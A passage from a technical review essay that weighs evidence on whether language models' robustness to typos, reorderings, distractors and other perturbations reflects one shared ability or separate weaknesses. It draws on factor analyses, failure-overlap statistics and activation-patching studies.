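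This analysis supported five factors, unlike those that found one dominant factor and no detectable second. The largest explained 72% of the variance that the five explained together. Kearns considers it a proxy for language model size and prefers a statistical model that includes size explicitly, in which the two largest factors explain 41% and 36%. There is reason to doubt this interpretation, because size predicted only 47% of the variance in the dominant factor. A version without size also produced almost the same split, 41% and 37%, once Kearns had converted the scores to log-odds and allowed for guessing. The change of scale, rather than the inclusion of size, seems to have divided the dominant factor. The apparent number of abilities can depend on the units of the scores, a problem that also affects robustness drops.

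A link with size also doesn't count against shared difficulty. Larger models may be more capable because they are larger, in which case controlling for size removes part of the ability that a researcher wanted to measure. The adjusted correlations show only whether models of the same size that do well on one task also do well on others. They usually do, though less reliably.

A sample of thousands of models can also mislead. Many models on public leaderboards are modified copies of a few originals and inherit their strengths and weaknesses. Suppose the 4,395 models came in groups of 100 close relatives, and that traits within a group correlated at 0.8. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 99 × 0.8, which leaves the equivalent of about 55 independent models. If one popular original were bad at answering misspelt questions, hundreds of its descendants could share that weakness,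 which could then look like a general dimension of ability in language models.

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found more factors in a smaller sample. They tested 60 models on 44 tasks and described the results with eight factors, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, and exact adherence to facts and figures. Some tasks that look alike depended on different factors. For example, two question-answering sets did so because one requires graduate-level physics and the other mostly requires finding evidence in a text.

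The number of factors, eight, depends partly on the cutoffs Maimon and colleagues chose. They kept factors that explained more variance than a single task would by itself (Kaiser's rule) and also aimed to cover 85% of the variance. In a table of random scores for 60 models and 44 tasks, about 18 components would pass Kaiser's rule. Maimon and colleagues report that the factor structure was stable when they changed the tasks and models, so it is unlikely that all eight are noise, though some of the smaller ones could be.

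A finding of one strong factor can be consistent with a finding of eight weaker ones. Factor analysis determines the space in which the models differ but not the directions of its axes, just as a map can locate the same towns using north and east or north-east and north-west. Analysts often rotate the axes so that each factor involves only a few tasks. This makes the factors easier to interpret but can spread a general factor across several specific ones. The number of factors therefore doesn't show how many abilities a model has, let alone how many internal parts.

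### Whether robustness follows accuracy

None of these analyses measured robustness. If it is only a by-product of competence, a general factor in ordinary scores might be enough to account for it. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, make a case for this. They gave nine openly available models 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from judging whether film reviews are positive to graduate-level science. Each question appeared in 24 versions, which combined

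- two wordings of the instructions
- two or four worked examples
- no added noise, unusual characters in place of spaces, or 70 random characters at each end
- two settings for the randomness of the model's output.

A model counted as robust on a question only if all 24 of its answers were identical, whether right or wrong. Across the 54 combinations of nine models and six datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. On film reviews, the models' accuracy ranged from 95% to 97%, and the share of questions on which they were robust ranged from 81% to 94%.

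Some of this association is unavoidable. A question with inconsistent answers must have at least one wrong answer, so a model with 99% accuracy across 24 versions of each question must be consistent on at least 76% of the questions. This minimum falls to 28% at 97% accuracy and to zero below about 96%. The observed figures are much higher than these minimums, so arithmetic alone does not explain them.

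Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare the results with a random baseline in which the model has the same chance of success on every version of every question. If its accuracy is p, the chance that all 24 answers are correct is p^24, which is about 48% when p is 97% and only 0.5% when p is 80%. Every model was far more consistent than the baseline. They take this as evidence of robustness beyond what a high success rate implies.

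The baseline is too easy to beat because real questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a model gets every version of 60% of the questions right, and gets each version of the others right half the time. Its accuracy is 80%, and the baseline predicts almost no consistency, but the model is consistent on 60% of the questions. This is because some questions are very easy for it, not because it has any special resistance to changes in wording. Beating the baseline is therefore evidence that questions vary in difficulty, which is compatible with both explanations.

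The 92.4% also mostly reflects differences between datasets. About 87% of the variation in accuracy across the 54 results is between datasets rather than between models on the same dataset. So the main finding is that models answer easy material consistently and hard material inconsistently. This fits the idea that difficulty matters for every model, but comparing models requires looking within a dataset.

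The relationship is less regular there. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, two related OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, were within one point of each other in accuracy, but the larger was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%, a gap of 3.4 standard errors. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge this gap and consider such differences modest beside the overall trend. They are, but the 22 points would matter to someone choosing between these two models.

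Results that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reprint from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, vary even more. Among 14 models on WikiTableQuestions, a fairly easy set, accuracy and robustness correlate at about 0.98. On FinQA, a harder set of financial questions, the correlation among the same models is about −0.1. Much of the difference comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which had the lowest accuracy on FinQA, 4%, and the highest robustness, 63%. ToRR measures robustness by how little a model's scores vary, and the scores of a model that nearly always fails vary very little. Without Llama 3.1 8B, the FinQA correlation is about 0.6. Accuracy predicts this kind of robustness well only when models succeed on most questions.

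### Perturbations as interchangeable noise

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also tested whether the number of worked examples, the kind of added noise, the wording or the randomness setting affected accuracy. Around 70% of these effects were not statistically significant, and the rest explained at most 0.5% of the variance in correctness. They conclude that different perturbations are largely equivalent and may just be different ways of adding noise to the task.

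Their test can't establish this, because it measures average effects over all nine models. Suppose models A and B are equally able, and random characters lower A's accuracy by 10 points and raise B's by 10, while unusual spacing does the opposite. The effects cancel in the average, so the two kinds of noise look equivalent, even though B does better under one and A under the other. Detecting this difference requires a term for the combination of model and perturbation, the counterpart of delta, and the results tables include no such term.

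The effects are also larger than their small shares of the variance suggest. Most of the variance in correctness comes from how hard a question is, which leaves only a small percentage for anything else. On the dataset with the largest effect, where average accuracy was 73%, explaining 0.5% of the variance is equivalent to one kind of noise lowering accuracy by about 7 points and the others having no effect. Many published robustness drops are no larger than 7 points.

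The perturbations were also mild, and none added a plausible distractor or a false premise. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues say their conclusions may not extend to strong adversarial attacks. Unusual spacing and a string of random characters could well affect models in the same way, even if false premises affect them differently.

They conclude more broadly that robustness depends on competence at the particular task rather than on a fixed property of the model. This differs from the view that one ability explains everything. On the general-knowledge exam MMLU, Mistral Large 3 scored 84% and gpt-oss-20b scored 76%, but on the graduate science questions, gpt-oss-20b led by 68% to 44%. With only 100 questions, the MMLU gap could be chance, but the science gap is too large for that. If competence varies by task in this way and robustness follows it, robustness will vary by task too. Robustness would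 then add no dimension of its own, but explaining the results would still take more than one dimension.

### Changing the order of the evidence

Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, report a similarly strong link between ability and robustness, and give separate results for different perturbations. They tested 18 models that handle both text and images, presenting the same material in six orders. They shuffled answer options, passages of evidence, ranked documents, sets of images, or mixtures of text and images. The *flip rate* is the share of items on which a model's answer changed at least once. The rank correlation between estimated ability and average flip rate was about −0.95, so more capable models almost always changed their answers less often. The best model, Gemini-Pro 3.1, still changed its answer on 13.4% of items.

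Several features of the study favour a strong correlation. The models ranged from a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters to leading commercial systems, and their average flip rates ranged from 13% to 62%. The 18 models come from only seven families, and five of the models are from the Qwen family. Ability and flip rate were also estimated from the same trials. Whenever a model changed its answer to an item, at least one of its answers was wrong, which lowered its estimated ability.

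The item response model in the study cannot test for subtype-specific weaknesses, because its delta varies by type of shuffling, dataset and ordering but not by language model. The delta measures how much an ordering changes the difficulty for all the language models together, which assumes that none of them has its own weakness. The separate flip rates are more informative about such weaknesses.

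| Flip rate when shuffling | Answer options | Evidence passages | Ranked documents | Average of all five types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13% | 24% | 11% | 17% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 9% | 23% | 26% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 28% | 33% | 26% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 44% | 46% | 19% | 40% |

ChatGPT 5.5 is 4 points steadier than Claude Opus 4.7 when the answer options move, but 15 points less steady when the documents move. The datasets had between 70 and 200 items each, so the 4-point gap could be chance, but the 15-point gap probably isn't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and InternVL3.5 8B, a much weaker model, also switch order, with large gaps of 24 points on options and 14 on documents. Among the six commercial models, 4 of the 15 pairs have one model that is steadier on options and another that is steadier on documents.

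These reversals are in consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. Paruchuri and colleagues did not require the documents to contain the answer, so a weak model that often replied that it could not tell would have a low flip rate. For documents, they compared the text of short answers, so a model that only varied its phrasing could seem to change its answer. Phrasing is less likely to explain ChatGPT 5.5's result, because they scored passages the same way and its flip rate on those was about the same as Claude Opus 4.7's. Commercial models may also give different answers to an identical prompt. Paruchuri and colleagues measured this only for two Gemini models, where reordering caused substantially more changes than repetition did. Measuring accuracy under each type of shuffling, and repeating runs with the same order, would show whether the reversals are real.

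An average flip rate can track general ability almost perfectly even when individual models have large and opposite weaknesses, because those weaknesses partly cancel in the average.

### Tests that are missing from the table

A general factor describes the tests included in the analysis. The five benchmarks behind Krakauer's figure of 90% cover general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, and none consists of perturbed questions. Maimon and colleagues included a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. This test is closer to an adversarial subtype, and it grouped with instruction-following tasks. But they averaged each task over three prompts, which removes much of the variation a robustness study would need.

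Adding one adversarial subtype to a large set of ordinary tests wouldn't much change the share of variance explained by the first principal component, even if the subtype measured something different. Suppose ten benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.75. Their first principal component explains 77.5% of the variance. If a false-premise test with no correlation to the rest replaces one of them, the share falls only to 70%. Most people would still call that a dominant general factor, but it would be useless for predicting how a model handles false premises. You could see this from the new test's loading on the component, which would be zero.

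Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three neuropsychological tests for ten models, and the combined score correlated at 0.86 with an average of standard benchmarks. The part made up of multiple-choice visual pattern puzzles correlated with that average at only 0.09. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval for that second correlation runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the puzzles could measure something separate from general ability or be moderately related to it.

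## Whether one kind of failure predicts another on the same question

A model's scores on typos and distractors could rise and fall together even if the two perturbations made it fail on entirely different questions. To test whether it fails on the same questions, a researcher can create one version of each question with typos and another with distractors, then count how often the model gets both wrong.

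Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions correctly, but typos make it fail on 200 of them and distractors make it fail on 200. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, we would expect about 40 questions, a fifth of the 200, to be in both groups. An actual overlap of 130 would suggest a common cause, but it could also arise because some questions are harder than others.

| | Questions | Fail with typos | Fail with distractors | Fail with both | Expected if unrelated |
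|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 200 | 160 | 160 | 128 | 128 |
| Easy | 800 | 40 | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 130 | 40 |

Within each group, the two kinds of failure overlap exactly as often as they would if they were independent. A hard question has an 80% chance of failing with a distractor whether or not it failed with a typo. Difficulty therefore explains all 90 extra shared failures.

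The shared-difficulty explanation predicts this result, but the modular explanation allows it too, because two separate mechanisms could both work less well on hard questions. Other outcomes among equally difficult questions would be more informative. If typos and distractors still tended to break the same questions, they would have to share something more specific than difficulty. If they broke the same questions less often than chance, weakness to one would be associated with resistance to the other, which a single difficulty can't produce.

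The test also depends on measuring difficulty well. Suppose the researcher mistakenly puts 50 of the 200 hard questions in the "easy" group and 50 easy questions in the "hard" group. The expected overlap is then about 83, so the observed overlap of 130 still looks too high, even though difficulty is the only cause.

A question's difficulty can be measured without using the perturbed answers, either by how confidently the same model answers the original question or by how many other models get it right. A question can be difficult by one measure and easy by the other. Only the second measure resembles the single difficulty per question that the shared-difficulty explanation assumes.

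### Predicting failures on an unfamiliar kind of rewrite

Hu and colleagues used the first measure. They took 500 MMLU questions and rewrote each in six ways, which included adding red herrings and using cleft sentences (the construction that turns "Mary left" into "It was Mary who left"). Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the originals correctly, then failed on 193 of their 2,394 rewritten versions. These failures involved 93 questions. If every version had been equally and independently likely to fail, about 158 questions would have had at least one failure. So the model failed on some questions under several kinds of rewrite, although it failed on only one under all six.

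To explain this, they first used the *decision margin*, which they call decision reserve. A model scores each answer option before choosing, and the margin is the correct option's score minus the highest score among the wrong ones. A model with a small margin was close to choosing a wrong answer before anyone changed the question.

The other two quantities describe how a disturbance travels through the model. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers. Hu and colleagues recorded this list at the end of the original question and at the end of the rewritten one. The distance between the two lists at a given layer measures how much the rewrite disturbed the model there. They then divided the distance a few layers later by this first distance to see whether the disturbance had grown or shrunk, and called the ratio transmission. They measured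 it between layers 52 and 54 of Qwen's 64, and between layers 38 and 45 of the 60 in Google's Gemma 4 31B.

A logistic formula combines the three:

log-odds of failure = β₀ + β₁ × margin + β₂ × distance + β₃ × transmission

In the fitted formula, risk falls as the margin grows and rises with distance or transmission. To test the formula on red herrings, for example, Hu and colleagues fitted it to the other five kinds of rewrite, using only questions that were not in the test. They measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

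| | Margin alone | Margin, distance and transmission |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.869 | 0.953 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.787 | 0.910 |

For Qwen, the full formula scored between 0.945 and 0.959 on each of the six kinds of rewrite. In a related test, adding the kind of rewrite to the formula did not improve accuracy, which went from 0.952 to 0.951 for Qwen and from 0.910 to 0.905 for Gemma. If each kind caused failures in its own way, this information should have helped. Hu and colleagues also used the Qwen formula to search for risky rewrites of 241 new questions without looking at the model's answers. About 20% of the rewrites it selected caused failures, compared with 2.5% of those it rated as low-risk.

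The higher figures may be inflated for two reasons. Distance and transmission come from the model's processing of the rewritten question, and in Qwen from near the end of it, so the formula may partly be detecting a failure that is already under way. Only the margin is available in advance. Hu and colleagues also chose the layers that gave the best results on the same MMLU data. With layers ending at 48 instead of 54, the accuracy for Qwen was 0.877, hardly better than with the margin alone.

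On new questions from ReClor, a test of logical reading, the margin alone predicted Qwen's failures better than the full formula did (0.956 against 0.926). The formula also predicted a 10% failure rate on the rewrites, but only 2.5% failed. The comparison is imprecise because there were only 15 failures.

The six kinds of rewrite also differ from one another less than typos differ from false premises, and some may not be valid perturbations. An AI system checked a sample and judged that none of the cleft or compound sentences preserved the original task. The formula was about as accurate on the rewrites that passed this check (0.953) as on those that failed (0.961), so invalid rewrites probably don't explain its accuracy. It is unknown whether the formula would work for false premises.

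Difficulty cannot fully explain failures even on these rewrites, because all six versions of a question share the same original and therefore the same margin. Hu and colleagues formed 625 pairs, each with one failed and one successful version of the same question. Distance and transmission together identified the failed version in 81% of pairs. The kind of rewrite alone did so in 62%, so it is informative, but much less so. Shared difficulty could still explain these results if each rewrite adds its own amount of difficulty to each question. This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the theory harder to test unless someone can predict how much difficulty a rewrite will add.

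### No single direction of failure

Hu and colleagues reject the idea that every harmful rewrite pushes the model's internal state in the same direction. Such a direction could explain why the same three quantities might predict many kinds of failure, and a developer could look for it and cancel it. The researchers' reasons for rejecting the idea also limit what their formula can explain.

The formula uses how far a rewrite moves the internal state, but not the direction. It therefore gives two rewrites the same risk if their distance, margin and transmission are equal, even when one moves the state towards a wrong answer and the other makes the right answer more secure.

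They also tested more literally whether a rewrite causes failure by using up the margin. Halfway through Qwen, they estimated how much each rewrite's disturbance would reduce the correct option's lead, and compared this with the lead. The estimated reduction hardly ever exceeded the lead, even for rewrites that failed, and it predicted failures less well than the margin alone (0.683 against 0.869). These results did not support the simple picture of a rewrite pushing the model across a boundary, though the approximation may just have been too crude at that depth.

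The most direct evidence came from changing the order of the answer options. Hu and colleagues took ReClor questions that Qwen answered correctly in all four orders they tried, and tested 538 rewrites of them in each order. Thirty-two rewrites caused a failure in at least one order: 28 in one order, three in two, and one in three. If failures had been scattered at random, about one rewrite would have caused failures in more than one order. Four did, which suggests some consistency, but most rewrites that caused a failure in one order caused none in the others.

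Repairs also depended on the input. When Hu and colleagues edited Qwen's internal state using the difference between a question's original and rewritten versions, they corrected 16 of 37 failures. Edits of the same size in random directions corrected none in 148 attempts, and edits taken from other questions with the same correct letter corrected 10 in 148. They had to work out the useful direction separately for each question and each order of options. The same measurements can therefore predict failures that no single edit fixes.

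### Two misleading comments with little in common

Failures under two perturbations can also overlap no more than expected by chance. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested four models that choose actions on web pages without writing out any reasoning. Each of 1,440 arithmetic tasks appeared with two different misleading comments. One stated a wrong answer, and the other misinterpreted the data, for instance by claiming that a number shown as 2 really meant −2.

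Jev 1.13, a model from the company TypeSafe AI, answered 1,365 tasks correctly when they had no misleading comment. It failed 838 of them when a comment stated a wrong answer and 867 when a comment misinterpreted the data. The published totals imply that it failed 523 tasks under both conditions, close to the 532 expected if the two kinds of failure were unrelated. It failed another 315 only with the wrong answer and 344 only with the misinterpretation, so testing with just one type of comment would have missed some failures.

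For the other three models, the overlap can be calculated from how often each chose the particular wrong answer that a comment promoted. Both comments succeeded on 10.7% of tasks for Jev 1.14 and 28.5% for Microsoft Decision-1, less than the 13.3% and 31.8% expected if the successes were unrelated. For OpenAI's Luna Decisions, both succeeded on 30.2% of tasks, more than the expected 26.9%. All three differences are about five standard errors, so they are probably not due to chance.

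These figures combine easy and hard tasks, which here has the opposite effect from the one in the worked example. As the arithmetic became harder, the wrong answers misled the models more often and the false interpretations less often. Suppose a wrong answer breaks 30% of easy tasks and 80% of hard ones, a false interpretation breaks 80% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and the failures are unrelated within each group. With 500 tasks of each kind, 240 would fail under both, fewer than the roughly 303 that the overall failure rates predict. The failures of Jev 1.14 could therefore be unrelated, or even positively related, among tasks of equal difficulty. Counting the overlap separately at each of the benchmark's eight difficulty levels would show which.

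Even so, the opposite trends are hard to explain with a single scale of difficulty. Li and colleagues suggest that a model must be good at a calculation to be misled by false inputs, because it reaches the wrong answer by carrying the calculation through. If so, the skill that helps a model resist one comment also makes it more likely to be misled by the one with false inputs.

### Questions that many models fail

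The shared-difficulty explanation also requires the same questions to be hard for different models. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested this with questions that hide an impossible or self-defeating plan among irrelevant numbers. For example, someone who lives 50 metres from a car wash asks whether to walk or drive there to get the car washed. Some models recommend walking because the distance is short, but then the car would still be at home.

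Wu and colleagues gave 1,145 such questions to 12 models and fitted an item response model with one ability per model and one difficulty per question. They note that the estimated abilities ranked the models in nearly the same order as their raw scores. This is not evidence that one ability per model is enough, because in this type of model the estimated ability depends only on how many questions a model gets right. The two rankings would have agreed even if each model had its own unusual weaknesses.

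The shared failures are better evidence. All 12 models failed on 207 of the questions. If their failures had been unrelated, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 16 such questions. Some questions were clearly harder than others for every model.

Wu and colleagues also grouped the models by how much their failures overlapped. For each pair of models, they took the questions that at least one model failed and calculated the share that both failed. The weaker models clustered together, with high overlap, while Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model, had the lowest overlap with the others. They conclude that models below some threshold of ability converge on the same failures, and that training also affects which questions a model fails.

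Much of this pattern follows from the failure rates alone, because two models that each fail more than 85% of the questions must share most of their failures. The table compares the shared failures in four pairs of models with what would be expected if their failures were unrelated. The last column is the correlation between the two models' failures, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

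| Pair | Overlap | Expected if unrelated | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-R1 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.7 are one of the five most similar pairs by overlap, but their failures are less closely related than those of Claude and Doubao, one of the five least similar pairs. These results therefore give little support to the idea of a threshold. They give more support to the influence of training, because the most strongly related of these pairs consists of two models from the same developer.

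If each model had a single ability and each question a single difficulty, the correlations between models would all be positive, as they are in the table. Wu and colleagues could test whether this explanation is enough by fitting those abilities and difficulties and checking whether any two models still fail together more often than the fit predicts. The two DeepSeek models are the most likely to do so. The selection of questions complicates this test, because Wu and colleagues kept questions that at least one of four strong models had failed, and all four were among the 12 models they tested.

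### Questions that only one model finds fragile

A question can be hard for every model even if perturbing it doesn't lower every model's accuracy. To separate difficulty from fragility, researchers have to compare each model's accuracy on the original question with its accuracy on the perturbed one. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) did this in *The Illusion of Robustness* by placing about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before each question. They collected 20 answers to every question with the made-up words and 20 without, from eight models on four benchmarks.

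Average accuracy often changed little, but a small average change can hide large drops on some questions and large gains on others. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-5.4 fell by only 2.1 points overall. It fell by an average of 26.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions, after a correction for random variation, while other questions became easier. On the graduate science questions in GPQA, Mistral Large 3 lost 3.0 points overall and 53.2 points on the worst-affected tenth.

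The affected questions were different for each model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes in accuracy was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.02. The tenth of questions that lost the most accuracy in one model had an overlap of 0.09 with the corresponding tenth in another, by Wu and colleagues' measure, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. If the made-up words had added difficulty that depended on the question and not the model, the changes should have been correlated.

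Different kinds of irrelevant text affected a single model's answers to some of the same questions. Zhang and colleagues gave gpt-5.4 random tokens, unrelated web pages, and a history of other questions and answers. Across questions, the effects of different kinds of text had an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

This kind of comparison can produce a correlation by itself. Each change is the accuracy with added text minus a shared baseline, the accuracy without it. If an unlucky run of answers lowers the baseline, every kind of added text seems to help. Even if the text had no effect, two such changes would have a correlation of about 0.5. This problem doesn't arise between models, because each has its own baseline. It is probably minor here too, since changes caused by 10 tokens and by 10,000 tokens of made-up words presumably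 also shared a baseline, and their correlation for gpt-5.4 was only 0.08.

That low figure also complicates the division into subtypes. For gpt-5.4, two different kinds of text of similar length had more in common than short and long passages of the same kind. A benchmark that grouped its items by kind of distractor could miss differences in length that mattered more.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model's uncertainty about the original question predicts these changes, much as Hu and colleagues did with the decision margin. They measured uncertainty by p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers without added text. When the two were measured on separate sets of answers, uncertainty had a correlation of 0.21 with the size of the change and almost none with its direction. An uncertain model is therefore somewhat more likely to change its answer, for better or worse. Predicting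 failure was easier for Hu and colleagues because they only considered questions that the model had answered correctly, where any change of answer is a failure.

The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether models share fragile questions. On the 378 MMLU questions that Qwen and Gemma both answered correctly, Hu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.44 between the two models' fragility. Part of the conflict may come from what each study counted. Hu and colleagues counted failures without subtracting how unreliable each model already was on the original question, so a question that both models had only just answered correctly would look fragile in both. Their rewrites also changed the question itself, and a confusing rewrite would make any model less accurate, whereas the other study put made-up words in front of the question and left it intact.

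## Tracing perturbation failures inside a model

When two perturbations make a model fail on the same questions, the failures may have a common cause, but the overlap doesn't show where in the model that cause lies. The component claim, that typos and false premises cause failures in different parts of the model, needs evidence from inside the model. Researchers can collect this evidence from downloadable models, because they can read and change the numbers these models calculate while producing an answer.

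### Three runs of one question

A language model keeps a separate list of internal numbers for each token of a question. *Activation patching* means copying some of these numbers from one run of the model into another to find which ones change the output. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the basic experiment as two prompts and three runs. Suppose a model can solve "Ann has 5 pens and buys 3 more. How many pens does she have?" but answers 5 when the name is changed to Zoe.

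1. In the clean run, the model reads the question about Ann and answers 8. The researcher saves the list for every token at every layer.
2. In the perturbed run, the model reads the question about Zoe and answers 5.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the question about Zoe again, but at one layer the researcher overwrites the list for one token with the list saved from the clean run. The remaining layers then work as usual.

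If the answer returns to 8, the copied numbers were enough to correct the failure. The researcher then repeats the third run with other layers and tokens. *Lost in Reordering* (2026) used this procedure on grade-school problems that a model had solved in their original form but failed when they were reordered.

Some successful patches are uninformative. Replacing the list for "Zoe" before the first layer just puts Ann back into the question, and replacing the list for the last token after the final layer just copies the answer. Patches between these two extremes are more useful. If restoring the name works up to layer 6 but not beyond, the damage has spread to other tokens by then. If restoring the "3" works from layer 7 onwards, the new name has affected how the model handles that number.

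Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, measured this spread in a small model they trained to continue number sequences. At the first layer, restoring a corrupted token changed the model's preference for the right answer about 20 times as much as restoring an intact one. A few layers later the intact tokens mattered more, and near the end almost the whole effect was at the last token, where the model makes its prediction. They found the same shift in five ordinary language models when they replaced or misspelt words. But any information in a question must take this route to reach the answer, so a shared route is only weak evidence that two perturbations cause the same fault.

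Researchers can also copy activations in the other direction, from the perturbed run into the clean one, to see which patches break a correct answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why the two directions can give different results. Suppose the model needs one part to read the 5 and another to read the 3, and the new name disrupts both. Restoring one part alone doesn't bring back the right answer, but breaking either one is enough to lose it. If the second part is instead a backup for the first, restoring either is enough, and breaking one does little because the other takes over. Real models have such backups, although in one case the paper cites, the backup made up for only about 70% of the loss.

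Patching finds only the parts that respond to the difference between the two prompts. The questions about Ann and Zoe require the same addition, so patching between them won't normally reveal where the model adds. Inserting activations from another prompt can also change an answer for incidental reasons. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) checked for this by copying from an unrelated item. Patches from the matching item restored roughly all of the lost preference for the right answer in every model, while patches from other items weakened that preference further on average. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that conclusions can depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt and score the effect.

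### Distance is not effect

Hu and colleagues used a simpler method, measuring the distance between the clean and perturbed lists of internal values. This shows where a perturbation changes the values but not whether the change matters. For example, the lists for "Zoe" and "Ann" have to differ even in a model that solves both problems.

Small differences in a model's internal states can have large effects on its predictions. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) swapped internal states between pairs of contexts. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the final-layer states for the two contexts looked similar, but swapping them consistently changed which words the model predicted.

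Large internal differences can also be fairly harmless. Labiosa and colleagues inserted, swapped or mistyped characters in mathematics problems. At the last layer, these changes moved the internal values of Llama-3-8B at least four times as far as those of Phi-3.5. Yet Llama-3 still solved 87–90% of the problems it had solved before, while Phi-3.5 solved only 60–72% of its own. Distances in different models are not strictly comparable, but using them to rank the robustness of these two models would have given the wrong order.

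Within a single model, distance from the clean state sometimes predicts failure. In Garg and Beck's small model, it predicted failure well even among equally corrupted sequences. In the ordinary language models, it worked best when Garg and Beck deleted or replaced words in reading-comprehension questions. With misspellings and distractors, failures were often as close to the clean state as successes. These milder corruptions may cause failure in a different way, or they may change the internal values too little for this measure to detect.

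Garg and Beck also tested whether the effect of a disturbance grows in proportion to its size. When they moved the internal state a quarter of the way from clean to corrupted, a proportional estimate of the effect was accurate for both successes and failures. When they moved it the full distance, the estimate was several times further off for failures than for successes. Distance alone would therefore be a poor measure of harm for the failures, which are the cases researchers want to explain.

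### Three models with three profiles

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, applied patching to failures under two mild perturbations. They took 677 problems from GSM8K and either changed the characters' names or rewrote the numbers, such as turning "$5" into "5 dollars". A problem counted as a failure if a model solved the original but not the altered version. For 60 failures per model, they restored the clean values at the altered tokens, one layer at a time, and measured how many failures this corrected.

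| | Failures with new names | Failures with rewritten numbers | Corrected by patching | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 (5.0%) | Distributed |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 (71.7%) | Localized |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 (0%) | Entangled |

Han and colleagues call a model's failures localized if patching corrects more than half of them. If patching corrects fewer than a tenth, they classify the failures using a second test. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. In the second test, they switched off one of these at a time. They call the failures distributed if switching off attention corrects more of them, and entangled if switching off the MLP does.

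These profiles distinguish models but not subtypes, because each recovery rate combines both perturbations. Llama-3's 43 corrected failures could be an even mixture or nearly all of one kind. The models also rank in the same order on both perturbations, with Qwen failing least and Mistral most, so there is no reversal to explain. If the profiles are right, models can differ greatly internally and still rank as though they differed in only one ability.

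The distinction between distributed and entangled is weakly supported. Switching off attention corrected 27 of Mistral's failures and switching off an MLP corrected 21, compared with 24 and 29 for Qwen. Each gap is about one standard error. Switching off a part can also correct a failure by chance. Oddly, deleting an MLP's output corrected nearly half of Qwen's failures, while restoring the right values corrected none. A model that is almost undecided between two answers may switch back after any disturbance, and each of Qwen's failures had 28 chances to be corrected this way, one per layer.

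The low recovery rates may also reflect a problem with the patching. Restoring the altered tokens at the first layer should nearly recreate the original question, so any model should show some recovery. But "$5" and "5 dollars" may differ in token count, as may two names. If the tokens don't line up, patching puts the saved activations in the wrong positions.

Labiosa and colleagues used a control that would help settle this. They patched every layer at once, which should restore the original answer if the procedure works. With typos and similar changes, this corrected all of Phi-3.5's failures and 90% of Llama-3's, but only 67% of Qwen2.5-7B's and at most 65% of Mistral's. They treated results from any model below 80% as exploratory. Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral are from the same families as the two models with low recovery in *Fragile Reasoning*. A ceiling of 67% would not explain a result of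 0%, but the ceiling for Han and colleagues' questions could be lower. The larger Qwen2.5-14B passed the control, and restoring single layers in its first third corrected 73% of failures. Patching in random values corrected 20.5%, which confirms that some answers switch back after an arbitrary disturbance.

Han and colleagues tested their profiles by trying to repair the failures, and expected Llama-3's failures to be the easiest to repair. They added the average difference between original and altered inputs to the models' internal values, which corrected 12.2% of failures in Llama-3, 7.2% in Qwen and 5.2% in Mistral. This fits the prediction, but a random guess among three models would have been right a third of the time.

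They also tracked each layer's provisional prediction, found by applying the model's last step early. The predictions for the original and altered questions diverged earlier in failures than in other cases, on average at layer 9.1 instead of 11.6 in Mistral. But the layer of divergence identified individual failures little better than guessing, with scores of 0.54 to 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

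To test the modular explanation, the study would need separate patching results for names and numbers within each model, using failures where the original answers were about equally secure. Researchers could find which parts of Llama-3 correct name failures when restored, then restore the same parts in number failures. If that worked about as well, a shared cause would be more likely. If each kind of failure had its own set of parts and neither set helped with the other, that would support the claim that the failures come from different components. To explain a reversal, the study would also need two models whose ranking changes between the two perturbations.

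### Layers that change, cause and compensate

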